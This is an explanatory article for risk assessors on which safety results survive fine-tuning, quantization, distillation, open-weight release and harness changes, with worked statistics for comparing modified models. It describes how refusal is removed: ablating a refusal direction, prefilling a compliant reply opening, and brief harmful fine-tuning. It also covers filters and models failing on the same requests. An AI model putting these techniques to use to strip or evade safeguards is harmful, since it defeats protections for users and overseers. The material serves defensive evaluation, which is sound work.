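# Which safety properties travel with model weights and which stay with the deployment

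## What model weights contain and what a deployment adds

Large language models are the programs behind chatbots and, increasingly, software agents that carry out tasks on a computer. Before releasing a model, a developer usually tests its safety, for example by checking whether it declines dangerous requests and how much it could help with them if it didn't. Customers and regulators rely on the published results. But the model people use often differs from the one the developer tested, so a safety claim about the tested version may not be true of the one in use.

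Suppose a developer tests a chat model on its own servers, with its own instructions before each conversation and a filter that screens what users type. Almost none of the harmful test requests succeed. The developer then publishes the model for download. A company downloads it, trains it further on two years of customer emails, and compresses it to a quarter of its size to fit on a cheaper machine. The company then connects the model to a mailbox and a payment system, where it handles refund claims as an agent. The company's risk officer has the developer's test results and needs to know which of them still apply.

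Some of those results depended on the model's weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how it turns input into output. Others depended on the developer's deployment, meaning everything around the weights in use: instructions, tools, filters, monitoring, access rules and the people who run them. The download included the weights but not the deployment. The company has since altered the weights, so the officer cannot assume that even the results that depended on them still hold.

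### How training produces the weights

A language model is a neural network, which consists of many layers of simple processing units with connections between them. Each connection has a strength, called a weight. During training, the network makes a prediction, and an algorithm measures the error and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it. Large models have hundreds of billions of weights. After training, the weights are stored in a file as a very long list of numbers, and anyone who copies the file has the model.

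The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a review of the science for governments, describes two main stages of training. The first and longest is pretraining, in which the network learns to predict what comes next in an immense quantity of text, much of it from the internet. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The resulting base model has learned grammar, facts and programming, along with some knowledge that its developer might have preferred to exclude. It continues whatever text it receives, so if given a dangerous question, it may well continue with an answer.

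Post-training turns the base model into something more like an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer trains it on examples of good responses. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate its outputs, and training shifts the weights towards producing the kind they rate highly. For mathematics and code, an automatic check of the answer can replace the human rating. Most of the way the model responds to users comes from this stage, including refusal (declining harmful requests) and dispositions (broader tendencies, such as honesty, that show across many situations).

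Post-training adjusts the weights that pretraining produced and adds no separate safety component that an assessor could inspect by itself, although researchers can link refusal to a particular direction in the model's internal activations. Anyone who later changes the weights for an unrelated purpose, such as writing better customer emails, is therefore also changing the numbers that refusal depends on.

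### What surrounds the weights

Model weights do nothing until somebody runs them, so Bengio and colleagues distinguish the model from the system. GPT-5, for example, is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat interface, content processing and web access.

A message to a chat service passes through most parts of a deployment. An input filter, often a smaller model, may check the user's question and block it. If the question passes, software assembles the main model's input, starting with the system prompt and followed by the conversation. The system prompt contains the deployer's instructions, which might restrict the assistant to questions about one product. The software also adds the chat template's special markers, which show which text comes from the system, the user and the assistant. Post-training used conversations in the same layout, so a different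 template gives the model input unlike its training examples. The weights then produce a reply piece by piece, and an output filter may check it before the user sees anything. The provider can also keep records of use and close the accounts of people who keep trying to cause harm.

Filters, usage monitoring and account bans are host-side safeguards, meaning that whoever serves the model runs them. They can work very well, but they apply only to traffic that passes through that host.

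An agent also needs a harness, which some papers call a scaffold: the prompts and software that let a model use tools and work in steps. The harness tells the model which tools are available, finds any request to use one in the model's output (a search or a payment, for example), carries out the action and returns the result as new text. It repeats this cycle until the task is done. A harness can be released after the model. The Chinese company Zhipu AI released its GLM-5.2 model in June 2026 and a harness for it at the start of July (Shen, 2026, *Zhipu AI's new tool turns GLM-5.2 into agent amid Anthropic rivalry*), so anyone who tested the model in June did so without this harness.

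### The changes and what each one alters

The table lists the changes that an assessor is most likely to meet between a tested model and one in use.

| Change | What somebody does | Weights | Surroundings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Trains a finished model further on a smaller set of data | Change | Stay the same, unless the model also moves to a new host |
| Distillation | Trains one model, the student, on the outputs or token probabilities of another, the teacher | The student has its own | Usually differ from the teacher's |
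| Quantization | Stores the weights with fewer bits each, so that the model is smaller and cheaper to run | Change slightly, almost everywhere | Stay the same, unless the model also moves to a new host |
| Open-weight release | Publishes the weights for anyone to download, run and change | Stay the same in an exact copy | Each new user supplies their own |
| New system prompt or chat template | Rewrites the standing instructions or the markers around the text | Stay the same | Change |
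| Change of harness | Gives the model different tools, or different software for working in steps | Stay the same | Change |

Fine-tuning can leave the original weights unchanged and train a small set of extra weights, called an adapter, which the software applies on top. This takes less compute but makes little difference to a safety assessment, because the model still computes its answers with different numbers from the original. Fine-tuning also doesn't require downloading the weights. OpenAI lets customers fine-tune GPT-5 through its own interface, so the weights change, but OpenAI still hosts the model and can keep filtering and monitoring. By contrast, an exact copy of an open-weight model has the tested weights but none of the developer's host-side safeguards.

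Distillation trains a student model on a teacher model's text or token probabilities, which are the probabilities the teacher assigns to each possible next word or word fragment. It does not copy the teacher's weights. The student can be much smaller, have a different internal design, and may have started as a third developer's model. A test result for the teacher is therefore evidence about the student only to the extent that the training data conveyed the tested behaviour.

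Quantization rounds each weight to the nearest value that can be stored in fewer bits. Going from 16 bits to 4 reduces the number of values a weight can take from 65,536 to 16, and the software usually rescales those 16 values for each small block of weights. This shrinks a model with 100 billion weights from about 200 gigabytes to about 50. The rounding changes nearly all the weights, each by a small amount.

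In the example, the company fine-tuned and quantized the weights the developer released, then put them in a harness with its own instructions. The company's officer can disregard the developer's results for the input filter because the company does not run that filter. The refusal results are for the model before the company changed it, and they may or may not still hold. There are probably no results for payments, because tests of a chat model record what it writes, while the company's copy can also move money.

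### Refusal and the attack success rate

Researchers usually measure refusal by sending a model a set of harmful test requests and counting how many it fulfils. The share it fulfils is called the attack success rate, and a lower rate is safer.

Suppose the developer's chat service receives 200 harmful requests. The input filter blocks 180, and the model declines 16 of the remaining 20 and fulfils 4, so the attack success rate is 4/200, or 2%. If the same weights run without the filter, all 200 requests reach the model. If it still declines four in five, it fulfils 40, a rate of 20%. The actual rate without the filter might well be lower, since the requests that get past the filter may also be the ones the model is most likely to fulfil. The 2% figure is correct for the service, but using it for the weights alone could understate their attack success rate by a factor of up to ten.

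The success rate also depends on how many attempts the attacker gets. An update to the first edition of the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) collected developers' own figures for prompt injections, inputs written to get round a model's safeguards, against major models released between April 2024 and July 2025. With ten attempts, attackers succeeded about half the time. If the attempts were independent, a success rate of 7% per attempt would produce that result, because the chance of ten failures in a row is 0.93 to the tenth power, or about 48%. Real attackers learn from their failures, so assuming independence is a simplification. Still, "7%" and "about half" could describe the same model, and two published rates are comparable only if the testers allowed the same number of attempts.

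They also need the same requests and the same standard for what counts as fulfilling one. A low rate can have a bad cause, since a model that refuses everything scores 0%, and so does a copy so damaged by compression that it outputs only gibberish.

### Why the question matters now

Losing a safeguard when weights are released matters more if downloadable models are close in capability to the closed ones that companies serve from their own machines. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives the newest estimate of the gap, as of December 3, 2026. For each open model, Raschka found the first publicly available closed model to score at least as high on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which puts models from different years on a common scale. The strongest open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, a level that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93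 days earlier. The strongest American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days behind. The closed leader, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

The figure depends on the date of measurement. Kimi's lag was 64 days when its weights came out on November 4, and it has grown by a day each day since. Raschka notes that labs may also have reached these scores earlier with private models, which would make the true lag longer.

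Most other measures give a lag of somewhat more than three months. The research group Epoch AI finds an average lag of four months since January 2026 on its own capability index. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gives about 4.4 months, based on how long a task AI agents can complete. The choice of test matters more than these small differences. In *How far behind are open models?*, an earlier analysis of 17 benchmarks, open models trailed by 4 to 6 months on public tests and by 8 to 10 months on tests with private questions. Public questions can leak into training data, so the longer estimate deserves some weight.

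Even ten months is a short time for this purpose. In 2025 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each added safeguards to new models because their own tests could not rule out that the models would help someone make a biological weapon. Those safeguards included deployment controls and real-time monitoring, which work only while the developer hosts the model. By any of the estimates above, open-weight models have since caught up with those models in general capability, although a general index does not measure how much they would help with biology in particular.

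Many people who use open-weight models run modified copies. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki et al., 2025) analysed download records up to August 2025 from Hugging Face, the main website for downloading these models. Three groups that mainly repackage other developers' models, for instance by quantizing them, accounted for over 22% of downloads of models less than a year old. Among the most popular models, quantized models' share of downloads rose from 3.8% in 2024 to 12.2% in 2025. These figures cover image and speech models as well as language models, and downloads are only a rough measure of use.

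Hugging Face's report for summer 2026, as quoted by Constellation Research, counts 151,448 models derived from Qwen, the model family of the Chinese company Alibaba, with roughly 180 to 210 more appearing each day. Most of these probably matter very little. 85.6% of all models on the platform have had fewer than 200 downloads in their lifetime, according to *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* (2026), a summary of the same report by the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻. But most of the American open-weight models with over 100 billion weights released in the first seven months of 2026 were also adaptations, in their case of Chinese models. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reported that in July the platform hosted more than 6,500 models tagged as having had their safeguards removed.

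Copies of a model can themselves be copied and modified. In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) traced family trees through 1.86 million models on Hugging Face. One IBM language model, Granite 3.1, had 146 descendants over five generations. Of its 18 direct offspring, 5 were fine-tuned and 13 were quantized, and all later generations descended from just two of the fine-tuned versions. About a third of the models on the platform had no model card, the page on which a developer describes a model and its risks, and cards tended to get shorter from parent to offspring. A company that picks up a third-generation copy may find no safety results for that copy, only those the original developer published for the original weights.

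## Work out what a safety claim depends on

The risk officer's first step is to rewrite "the model is safe" as a checkable claim. Safety engineers in aviation and nuclear power do this with a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) quotes a standard definition that requires the argument to show that a system is "safe for a given application in a given operating environment". A file of weights alone has no given application or operating environment.

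A usable safety claim specifies the behaviour, the user or attacker, and the exact configuration that the developer tested. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) show how to build such a claim about cyberattacks in *Safety case template for frontier AI*. They start with a threat actor, a route to harm and a target, for example a non-expert who uses the model to find and exploit weaknesses in critical infrastructure. They then replace "the model cannot help this person" with "the model fails this set of tasks". This replacement is justified only if the tasks and test conditions resemble real use, so they state that assumption in the argument, where a reader can dispute it.

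For the chat service described earlier, the developer's 2% might become:

> A member of the public who sends one of these 200 harmful requests, in English and in a single attempt, gets what they asked for at most 2% of the time. This holds for the released weights at 16 bits, with the developer's system prompt, chat template and input filter, and no tools connected.

The company can now check each phrase against its own copy. The developer's claim is still true, but little of it applies to the refund agent.

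### Four kinds of support

Even the precise version of the claim doesn't explain why the rate was so low. Feakins and colleagues criticise AI safety cases for resting mainly on good behaviour in tests at the time of deployment. They argue that aircraft are safe to fly because of engineering decisions throughout development, and that test flights are one part of the evidence. The reason for a low rate matters even more to someone who inherits a modified model, because a modification can undermine some reasons and leave others intact.

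A safety claim may depend on the model lacking the knowledge or skill to do harm. Goemans and colleagues call this inability, meaning that the system can't do the task even without safeguards. A model that refuses a test task gets the same score as one that can't do it, so evidence of inability has to come from tests in which the model makes a real attempt. Inability should survive most changes to the model, such as compression, which doesn't add missing knowledge. But training on the missing material could add it, and a search tool could make up for its absence. Developers can also create inability deliberately by removing knowledge from the training data. According to Goemans and colleagues, developers in 2024 still relied largely on inability. By 2025, as noted above, three leading developers could no longer do so for biological weapons.

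A safety claim may instead depend on the model refusing to do harmful things it is able to do, or on a broader disposition, such as honesty or not cheating on tasks. *Safety Cases* (2024) uses the term "trustworthiness" for systems that behave well despite being able to cause substantial harm, which could cover both. An assessor should assess the two separately, because a list of harmful requests can test refusal fairly directly, whereas a disposition has to hold in situations that nobody listed.

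Finally, a host-side safeguard may block the harm. Goemans and colleagues use the term "control" for the argument that the system cannot cause the harm given the safeguards around it.

These differences lead to predictions, which later sections compare with experiments.

| What the claim depends on | Where it is | Changes that should threaten it | Changes that should matter less |
|---|---|---|---|
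| The model lacks the knowledge or skill | Weights | Fine-tuning on the missing material; distillation from a more capable teacher; tools that fill the gap | Quantization; a new chat template |
| The model is able to help but refuses | Weights, sometimes with help from the system prompt | Almost any: fine-tuning, distillation, quantization, a new system prompt or template, tools | Running an exact copy with the original prompt and template |
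| The model has a broader disposition | Weights | Fine-tuning; distillation; a harness or system prompt that creates situations outside the tests | Quantization, though with less confidence |
| A host-side safeguard blocks the harm | Deployment | Any move to another host, including open-weight release; tools whose actions the safeguard does not check | Fine-tuning or quantization on the same host |

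Open-weight release affects all four rows over time. An exact copy lacks whatever knowledge the original lacks, but its new owners can train the copy to fill those gaps. Goemans and colleagues note that nobody can effectively take an open system offline once copies exist, so its safety case must anticipate more of what people may later do with it.

### Refusal and the first few tokens

Refusal looks the most fragile of the four, and research on how it works supports this. A language model writes its reply one token (a word or word fragment) at a time. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) gave 330 harmful instructions to the 7-billion-weight chat version of Meta's Llama 2. The model began 96.1% of its replies with "I cannot" or "I apologize".

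The researchers then tested the base model, which gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the instructions. When they started its reply with "I apologize, but I cannot", the figure fell to 2.1%. For the base version of Google's Gemma 7B, it fell from 85.4% to 1.0%. A model that has never learned to refuse will still finish a refusal that someone else has begun, because ordinary text that begins with a refusal usually continues as one. Safety training can therefore make a model refuse by changing little except the opening words of its replies.

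To find out whether real training had done so, Qi and colleagues compared each chat model with its base model at every position in a set of harmful answers. Their measure was the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

$$D_k = \sum_{w} p_{\text{chat}}(w)\,\log\frac{p_{\text{chat}}(w)}{p_{\text{base}}(w)}$$

The sum runs over every possible next token $w$. Both probabilities are conditional on the request and the tokens of the harmful answer before position $k$. The sum is zero where the two models make the same prediction and grows as their predictions diverge. For both Llama 2 and Gemma, it was high over the first few tokens and much lower afterwards, so safety training had mainly changed how the models began a reply.

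The probability of a complete harmful answer is the probability of its opening multiplied by the probability of the rest given that opening. Suppose these are 50% and 90% for a base model, or 45% overall. If training cuts the first to 0.1% and leaves the second unchanged, the total drops to 0.09%, which would look excellent in a test. But if anything gets the model past the opening, the chance of a harmful answer is still 90%. Real models are less extreme. The Llama 2 chat model produced harmful content in 42.1% of cases when five tokens of a harmful answer were already in place, and in 57.0% when 40 were.

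Usual training methods make this outcome likely. People who write example replies don't write ones that start to help with a crime and then stop halfway. Reinforcement learning scores the model's own replies, and once the model has learned to open with a refusal, almost none of those replies begin harmfully.

The same concentration helps explain why a little retraining can do so much damage. Training most strongly adjusts the predictions that a model gets most wrong, and when a safety-trained model is shown harmful answers, these are the opening tokens. In one experiment, six training steps raised the attack success rate from 1.5% to 87.9%. Qi and colleagues then repeated this kind of retraining with a penalty that kept the model's predictions for the first five tokens close to the original. The rate ended at 4.6%, against 88.9% without the penalty. This is the strongest evidence in the paper,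 because the researchers deliberately protected the opening tokens and most of the refusal survived.

Training can make refusal less shallow. Qi and colleagues trained Llama 2 further on replies that start harmfully and then turn into a refusal, and the 42.1% figure fell to 2.8%, although deliberate harmful retraining could still undo the protection. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that training in stages suppressed harmful text about three times as much in total as a standard method did, and 2.7 times as much at positions 20 to 100 of the reply. An assessor can reasonably ask whether the developer trained for deeper refusal and whether it tested replies that had already begun harmfully.

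*Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (Kwon, 2026) locates the weak point more closely, mostly in models with 1.5 to 3.8 billion weights. Kwon started replies with a compliant phrase, then artificially restored the model's internal signal for harm at different points. In one model, restoring it over the first half of a window of about twenty tokens brought back refusal in 42% of cases, about the same as restoring it over the whole window. Restoring it only at the onset of the reply brought back refusal in 9% of cases, and restoring it only over the second half did so in 6%. So refusal depends on an early stretch of several tokens, at least in this small model.

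The models in Kwon's experiments still detected that the requests were harmful. A probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, scored the requests they fulfilled as just as harmful as those they refused. Kwon points out that this follows partly from the experiment's design, because changing the start of the reply cannot alter what the model computed while reading the request. But *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that researchers could still read a signal of harm from deep within a harmful reply. So a modified model that answers a dangerous request may have stopped detecting the danger, or may detect it and answer anyway. *Silent Alarm* (Prosvirnin, Minchenkov and colleagues, 2026) argues that the text of the reply cannot show which of these is happening.

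### The refusal direction

As a model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers for each token, called activations. With thousands of numbers in the list, one can picture it as a point in a space of thousands of dimensions, and movement in a particular direction through that space may correspond to a concept. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, looked for a direction linked to refusal. They ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, averaged the activations for each set, and subtracted one average from the other:

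$$\mathbf{r} = \frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{t \in H}\mathbf{x}(t)\;-\;\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{t \in S}\mathbf{x}(t)$$

Here $H$ is the harmful set, $S$ is the harmless set, and $\mathbf{x}(t)$ is the activations at one layer and one token position just after instruction $t$. In two dimensions, for example, averages of (5, 2) and (1, 2) would give a difference of (4, 0), so only the first coordinate would separate the sets. The researchers calculated this difference in means for many layers and positions and chose the most effective one for each model.

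"Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction" studied 13 open chat models from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3 families, with between 1.8 and 72 billion weights. Without intervention, the models refused nearly all of 100 harmful instructions. When the researchers suppressed one direction in the models' internal activations, refusal fell sharply and unsafe answers appeared. When they strengthened it, the models also refused harmless requests, and one declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that it could be dangerous. Permanently changing the weights had the same effect as suppressing the direction while the model ran.

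After refusal was removed, most scores for knowledge, reasoning and mathematics barely changed, though accuracy on a test of common misconceptions fell consistently. In preliminary checks, the models' other chat behaviour also stayed much the same, which is a good reason to treat refusal and disposition as separate supports for a safety claim. The company's officer therefore can't use good benchmark scores to tell whether a model still refuses, and copies with refusal removed circulate openly.

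The system prompt, which is part of the deployment, still protected some of the altered models. On another set of 159 harmful requests, the altered Llama 2 7B had an attack success rate of 22.6% with its default system prompt and 79.9% without it. The altered Qwen 7B had a rate of 79.2% with its prompt and 74.8% without it, so the prompt did not protect it. Anyone who runs their own copy of a model can leave the system prompt out.

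### More than one direction

Arditi and colleagues described their work more as a proof that such a direction exists than as a careful study of how best to find it. They also left open whether the direction represents refusal or something like "danger". *Minionese* (2026) summarises later work by Zhao and colleagues, who found separate directions for harmfulness and refusal. This fits Kwon's finding that a model can register harm and still comply.

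There also seem to be several refusal directions. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) found regions of up to five dimensions in Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models where the directions they sampled affected refusal. Two directions at right angles can still influence each other as activations pass through later layers, so they counted directions as independent only if suppressing one left the strength of the other unchanged at every layer. Several directions passed this test and still affected refusal, though each additional one had a weaker effect.

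Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, compared 11 kinds of refusal, from declining to assist with crime to declining because a question is incomplete. The directions for different kinds of refusal typically had a cosine similarity of 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means identical directions and 0 means directions at right angles. Suppressing a direction calculated from a mixture of all 11 kinds undid 70% to 87% of refusals in three models. Suppressing a direction calculated from a single kind undid less than 40% in 30 of 33 results. The different kinds of refusal seem to share a core mechanism, and each also has some mechanisms of its own.

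Refusal does not depend on one particular set of weights. *Faithfulness to Refusal* (2026) used two methods, each of which selected 1% of a model's weights for producing refusal. Both selections worked in all four models tested, but they overlapped by only 3% to 6%.

The single direction is a less reliable guide in newer models. In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) calculated a direction for each of five models and suppressed it. Refusal of harmful requests fell from 68% to 33% in Command R 7B and by less in Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 70B, but rose from 78% to 94% in Qwen3 14B and from 66% to 100% in Gemma 3 27B. Only the Command R direction passed the check that Arditi and colleagues used to exclude directions with large side effects, which weakens the increases as evidence against the original finding. The signal along the direction was weaker in four of the five models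 when tools were present. Young (2026), in *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?*, compared five pairs of older and newer models and found that the newer ones retained from 1 percentage point less to 37 points more refusal after direction-based removal.

Refusal depends heavily on a few tokens and a few directions, which explains why people can remove it easily when they try. But a small incidental change to the weights doesn't necessarily weaken it. In *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, Kaya (2026) added random changes to small chat models, each as large as the rounding error from 4-bit quantization. These changes moved refusal by up to several points in either direction, with an average close to zero. Some altered copies shifted along the refusal direction without behaving any differently. The officer therefore has to test a particular copy to find out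 how such a change affected it.

### When two layers fail on the same requests

Many safety claims depend on refusal and a host-side safeguard together. Take another model, which fulfils 2% of the harmful requests that reach it, on a host whose filter misses 5% of harmful requests. The share that succeeds is

$$P(\text{success}) = P(\text{model fulfils}) \times P(\text{filter misses, given that the model would fulfil})$$

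If the two failures are independent, the filter also misses 5% of the requests that the model would fulfil, so both fail on 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.1% of harmful requests. The table shows what happens to 100,000 harmful requests under other conditions.

| Situation | Calculation | Requests that succeed |
|---|---|---|
| Both layers work and fail independently | 0.02 × 0.05 | 100 (0.1%) |
| The filter is absent | 0.02 × 1 | 2,000 (2%) |
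| Refusal is gone and the filter works | 1 × 0.05 | 5,000 (5%) |
| Both layers work but fail on the same requests | 0.02 × 1 | 2,000 (2%) |
| Both are gone | 1 × 1 | 100,000 (100%) |

The rows without refusal assume the worst case, in which the model fulfils every request. Moving the weights to a host with no filter multiplies successful requests by 20, and they multiply by up to 50 if the model stops refusing but the filter still works. If a developer publishes only the 0.1%, the next user can't work out either number.

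The filter and the model can each test well alone and still fail on the same requests. If the filter catches 95,000 of 100,000 requests and the model alone would refuse 98,000, all 2,000 that the model would fulfil could be among the 5,000 that the filter misses. In that case the filter prevents no harm. Real systems probably fall between this case and independent failure. If the filter missed 40% of the requests that the model would fulfil, 0.8% of all requests would succeed, eight times the 0.1% expected if the layers failed independently.

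How much the monitor's failures overlap with the model's depends on the attack. Kwon points out that a monitor reading only the user's request is immune to an attack that alters only the start of the reply, because the request hasn't changed. An attack that disguises the request could mislead both the monitor and the model. Kwon's probe gave harmful requests an average harm score of 0.97 when they were worded like those in its training set and 0.49 when they were worded differently. If unfamiliar wording also gets past the model's refusal, the monitor and the model will tend to fail together, though Kwon did not measure how often they do.

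An assessor with access to both layers can directly measure how often they fail on the same request by running the model without the filter, collecting the harmful requests it fulfils, and sending those through the filter. Out of 1,000 harmful requests, this model would fulfil about 20, and a filter whose errors were independent of the model's would miss about one of those. If the actual filter misses ten, the developer should not have multiplied the two failure rates.

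## Compare the changed model with the original

The company has changed the weights, so the officer has to check which claims about the original weights still hold. The most direct way is to give both models the same prompts and compare their answers to each one. The company can do this because the developer published the original weights. Both models should run with the same system prompt, chat template and sampling settings, so that any consistent difference can be attributed to the weights.

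The scorer should see the answers in shuffled order, without knowing which model wrote which. Someone who expects the changed model to be worse may score its borderline answers more harshly. The human scorers in *SARSteer* (2025), a study of models that process audio, saw neither the model's identity nor the verdict of the automatic judge they were checking.

### Count the disagreements

Suppose the officer tests both models on 400 harmful requests and counts each answer as either a refusal or a fulfilment. The original refuses 320 requests (80%) and the changed model refuses 300 (75%).

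| | Changed model refuses | Changed model fulfils |
|---|---|---|
| Original refuses | 286 | b = 34 |
| Original fulfils | c = 14 | 66 |

Here b is the number of prompts that only the original refused, and c is the number that only the changed model refused. The other 352 prompts don't affect the difference between the two rates. With n prompts in total, the drop in the refusal rate and its standard error are

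$$\text{shift} = \frac{b-c}{n}, \qquad \text{SE} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b+c-\frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}$$

The shift is 20/400, or 5 percentage points, and the standard error is √47/400, or about 1.7 points. A 95% interval of 1.96 standard errors either side runs from about 1.6 to 8.4 points. The changed model almost certainly refuses less often than the original, though the difference could be small.

Treating the two refusal rates as if they came from separate sets of prompts is a common mistake. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) points out that this usually overstates the uncertainty, because when one version handles a request well, the other usually does too. In the example, the mistake would widen the interval to between −0.8 and 10.8 points, and the officer might conclude that the refusal rate had not changed.

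The exact McNemar test asks how surprising the split between b and c would be if the change had no net effect. Each disagreement would then be equally likely to go either way, like the toss of a fair coin. The two-sided p-value is the chance of a split at least as uneven as the one observed:

$$p = 2\sum_{k=0}^{\min(b,c)}\binom{b+c}{k}\left(\frac{1}{2}\right)^{b+c}$$

If b and c are equal, p is 1. For 34 against 14, p is 0.0055, or about 1 in 180. The exact test gives fewer false alarms than its nominal rate allows, but it also misses more real losses. *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* (Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake, 2013) applied the test to 9,595 scenarios with no true difference and found an average false alarm rate of about 2%, against a nominal rate of 5%. The paper recommends the "mid-p" version, which subtracts the probability of the observed split and here gives 0.0038.

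Now suppose b is 24 and c is 22. The models disagree on 46 prompts, nearly as many as before, but the refusal rate falls by only half a point and the p-value is 0.88. The changed model fulfils 24 requests that the original refused, but an officer who saw only the two refusal rates would think the models behaved almost identically. If most of those 24 requests concern payment fraud, the difference matters a good deal for a refund agent.

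This kind of cancellation is common. Singh's *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) collected 1,707 comparisons between a compressed model and its original on ordinary capability tests. The two scores were identical in 145 of them, but in 128 of those the models had answered different questions correctly. Kübler and colleagues object to treating such differences as damage, since answers also change when nobody has changed the model. The officer can allow for this by running the original twice and counting how often its answers differ. An 8-bit copy, which rounds the weights only slightly, can provide a similar baseline for a 4-bit one. If the original's two runs differ on 40 prompts, 46 differences between the original and the changed model are unremarkable.

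### Set a margin before the test

A p-value of 0.88 doesn't show that the two models are equally safe. *Beyond "Non-Significant" Results* (Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner, 2026) explains that a non-significant result can mean that there is no meaningful difference or that the test was too small or too noisy to find one. For example, with 20 prompts, b = 3 and c = 1, the refusal rate has dropped by 10 percentage points, but the p-value is 0.63.

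To support a claim of equivalence, the officer must first choose a margin, the largest difference that is too small to matter. The standard method, two one-sided tests, establishes equivalence if the 90% interval for the shift lies entirely within that margin in both directions. For b = 24 and c = 22, the interval runs from −2.3 to 3.3 points, so the test establishes equivalence within 5 points but not within 2.

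The number of prompts needed depends on how often the models disagree. If they disagree on a share $d$ of prompts and the margin is $m$,

$$n \approx \frac{8.56\,d}{m^2}$$

This gives an 80% chance of demonstrating equivalence if the true difference is zero. A real difference would require more prompts. Singh uses 6.18 instead of 8.56, which lowers the chance to about 60%. At the 11.5% disagreement rate here, a 5-point margin requires about 394 prompts and a 2-point margin about 2,460.

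No general rule determines the margin. *Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) bases it on the smallest effect of interest and recommends setting it before seeing the result, because otherwise a researcher could choose a margin to fit the result. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) used 2 points because no smaller difference would plausibly affect a decision to deploy. In one comparison, it found that a harness called ReAct had a statistically significant effect that was within the margin, so the effect was probably real but too small to matter.

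A fixed margin can be too generous when the original rarely fails. If refusal falls from 98% to 96%, the attack success rate doubles from 2% to 4%. The officer could instead base the margin on the consequences. If the refund agent receives 1,000 harmful requests a year, a 2-point drop in refusal means 20 more succeed. Writing down the margin and the reasoning behind it would improve on common practice. Singh audited 16 published claims that a compressed model was as good as its original, and none included a numerical margin set in advance.

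### What zero failures can establish

If the changed model refuses all 400 requests, the result rules out a true failure rate above about 0.75% with 95% confidence. A model with failure rate p has a (1 − p)⁴⁰⁰ chance of refusing every request, and this chance falls to 5% when p is about 0.75%. Dividing 3 by the number of trials gives a quick approximation of this upper limit.

At a rate of 0.75%, 75 of 10,000 harmful requests could still succeed. A model that fails once in a thousand requests has a 67% chance of passing all 400 trials. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that if the true failure rate is 1%, 299 prompts are enough to bring the chance of a clean result below 5%. A clean result provides little evidence about much rarer failures. For example, 520 clean trials reduce the odds that the rate is 0.1% rather than 0.05% by only 23%.

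These figures are valid only if the trials are roughly independent and the test prompts resemble real use. Four hundred rewordings of the same ten requests provide much less evidence than 400 different requests. Attackers also look for weaknesses the test didn't cover.

### Random variation between runs and between copies

A model can refuse a request once and fulfil it the next time. Software usually chooses each token partly at random. A seed sets the starting point for the random choices, and a setting called temperature controls how much chance is involved. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) tested 876 harmful prompts on four models with 7 to 12 billion weights. Each model received each prompt 20 times, once for every combination of four temperatures and five seeds. A judge model labelled each answer as refusal, partial help or compliance. Depending on the model, 18% to 28%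 of prompts received more than one label.

Even at temperature zero, where the software always picks the most likely token, 5% to 12% of prompts changed label between seeds. Small rounding differences in the hardware can alter an answer, and the judge can label identical answers differently. For Llama 3.1 8B, a single run matched the majority label of five runs on 98.7% of prompts at temperature zero and on 90.3% at temperature 1. The officer should test at the temperature the agent will use, with several runs per prompt if that temperature is above zero. Because five runs of the same 400 prompts aren't 2,000 independent trials, the simplest solution is to average the runs for each prompt and calculate the shift and its standard error from the 400 differences between the two models.

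Training also adds randomness, as Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) showed in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*. They fine-tuned two small models, Llama 3.2 1B and Mistral 7B, on two general-purpose question-and-answer datasets, Dolly and Alpaca. Each dataset had 14,624 examples, with safety-related questions removed. They repeated each combination five times, changing only the random seed, and saved a copy after each of five passes through the data. They tested 150 fine-tuned copies on the 440 harmful requests in the SORRY-Bench benchmark, at temperatures of 0 and 0.7, and collected 432 sets of answers.

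Fine-tuning on these data substantially increased the share of harmful requests fulfilled in all four combinations, but the size of the increase was much less predictable. In the most extreme case, Llama after four passes through Dolly, the share was 73% with one seed and 82% with another. Scores also varied between repeated tests of a single copy, generally more for fine-tuned copies than for the originals. Training Llama on its own answers to the same questions reduced safety far less, which suggests that new content causes most of the decline.

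The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini through OpenAI's interface, and afterwards it fulfilled fewer harmful requests on average. OpenAI's log showed a policy check before each fine-tuned model was released for use, and the researchers suspected other safeguards were also active, so they couldn't tell how much of the result came from the weights.

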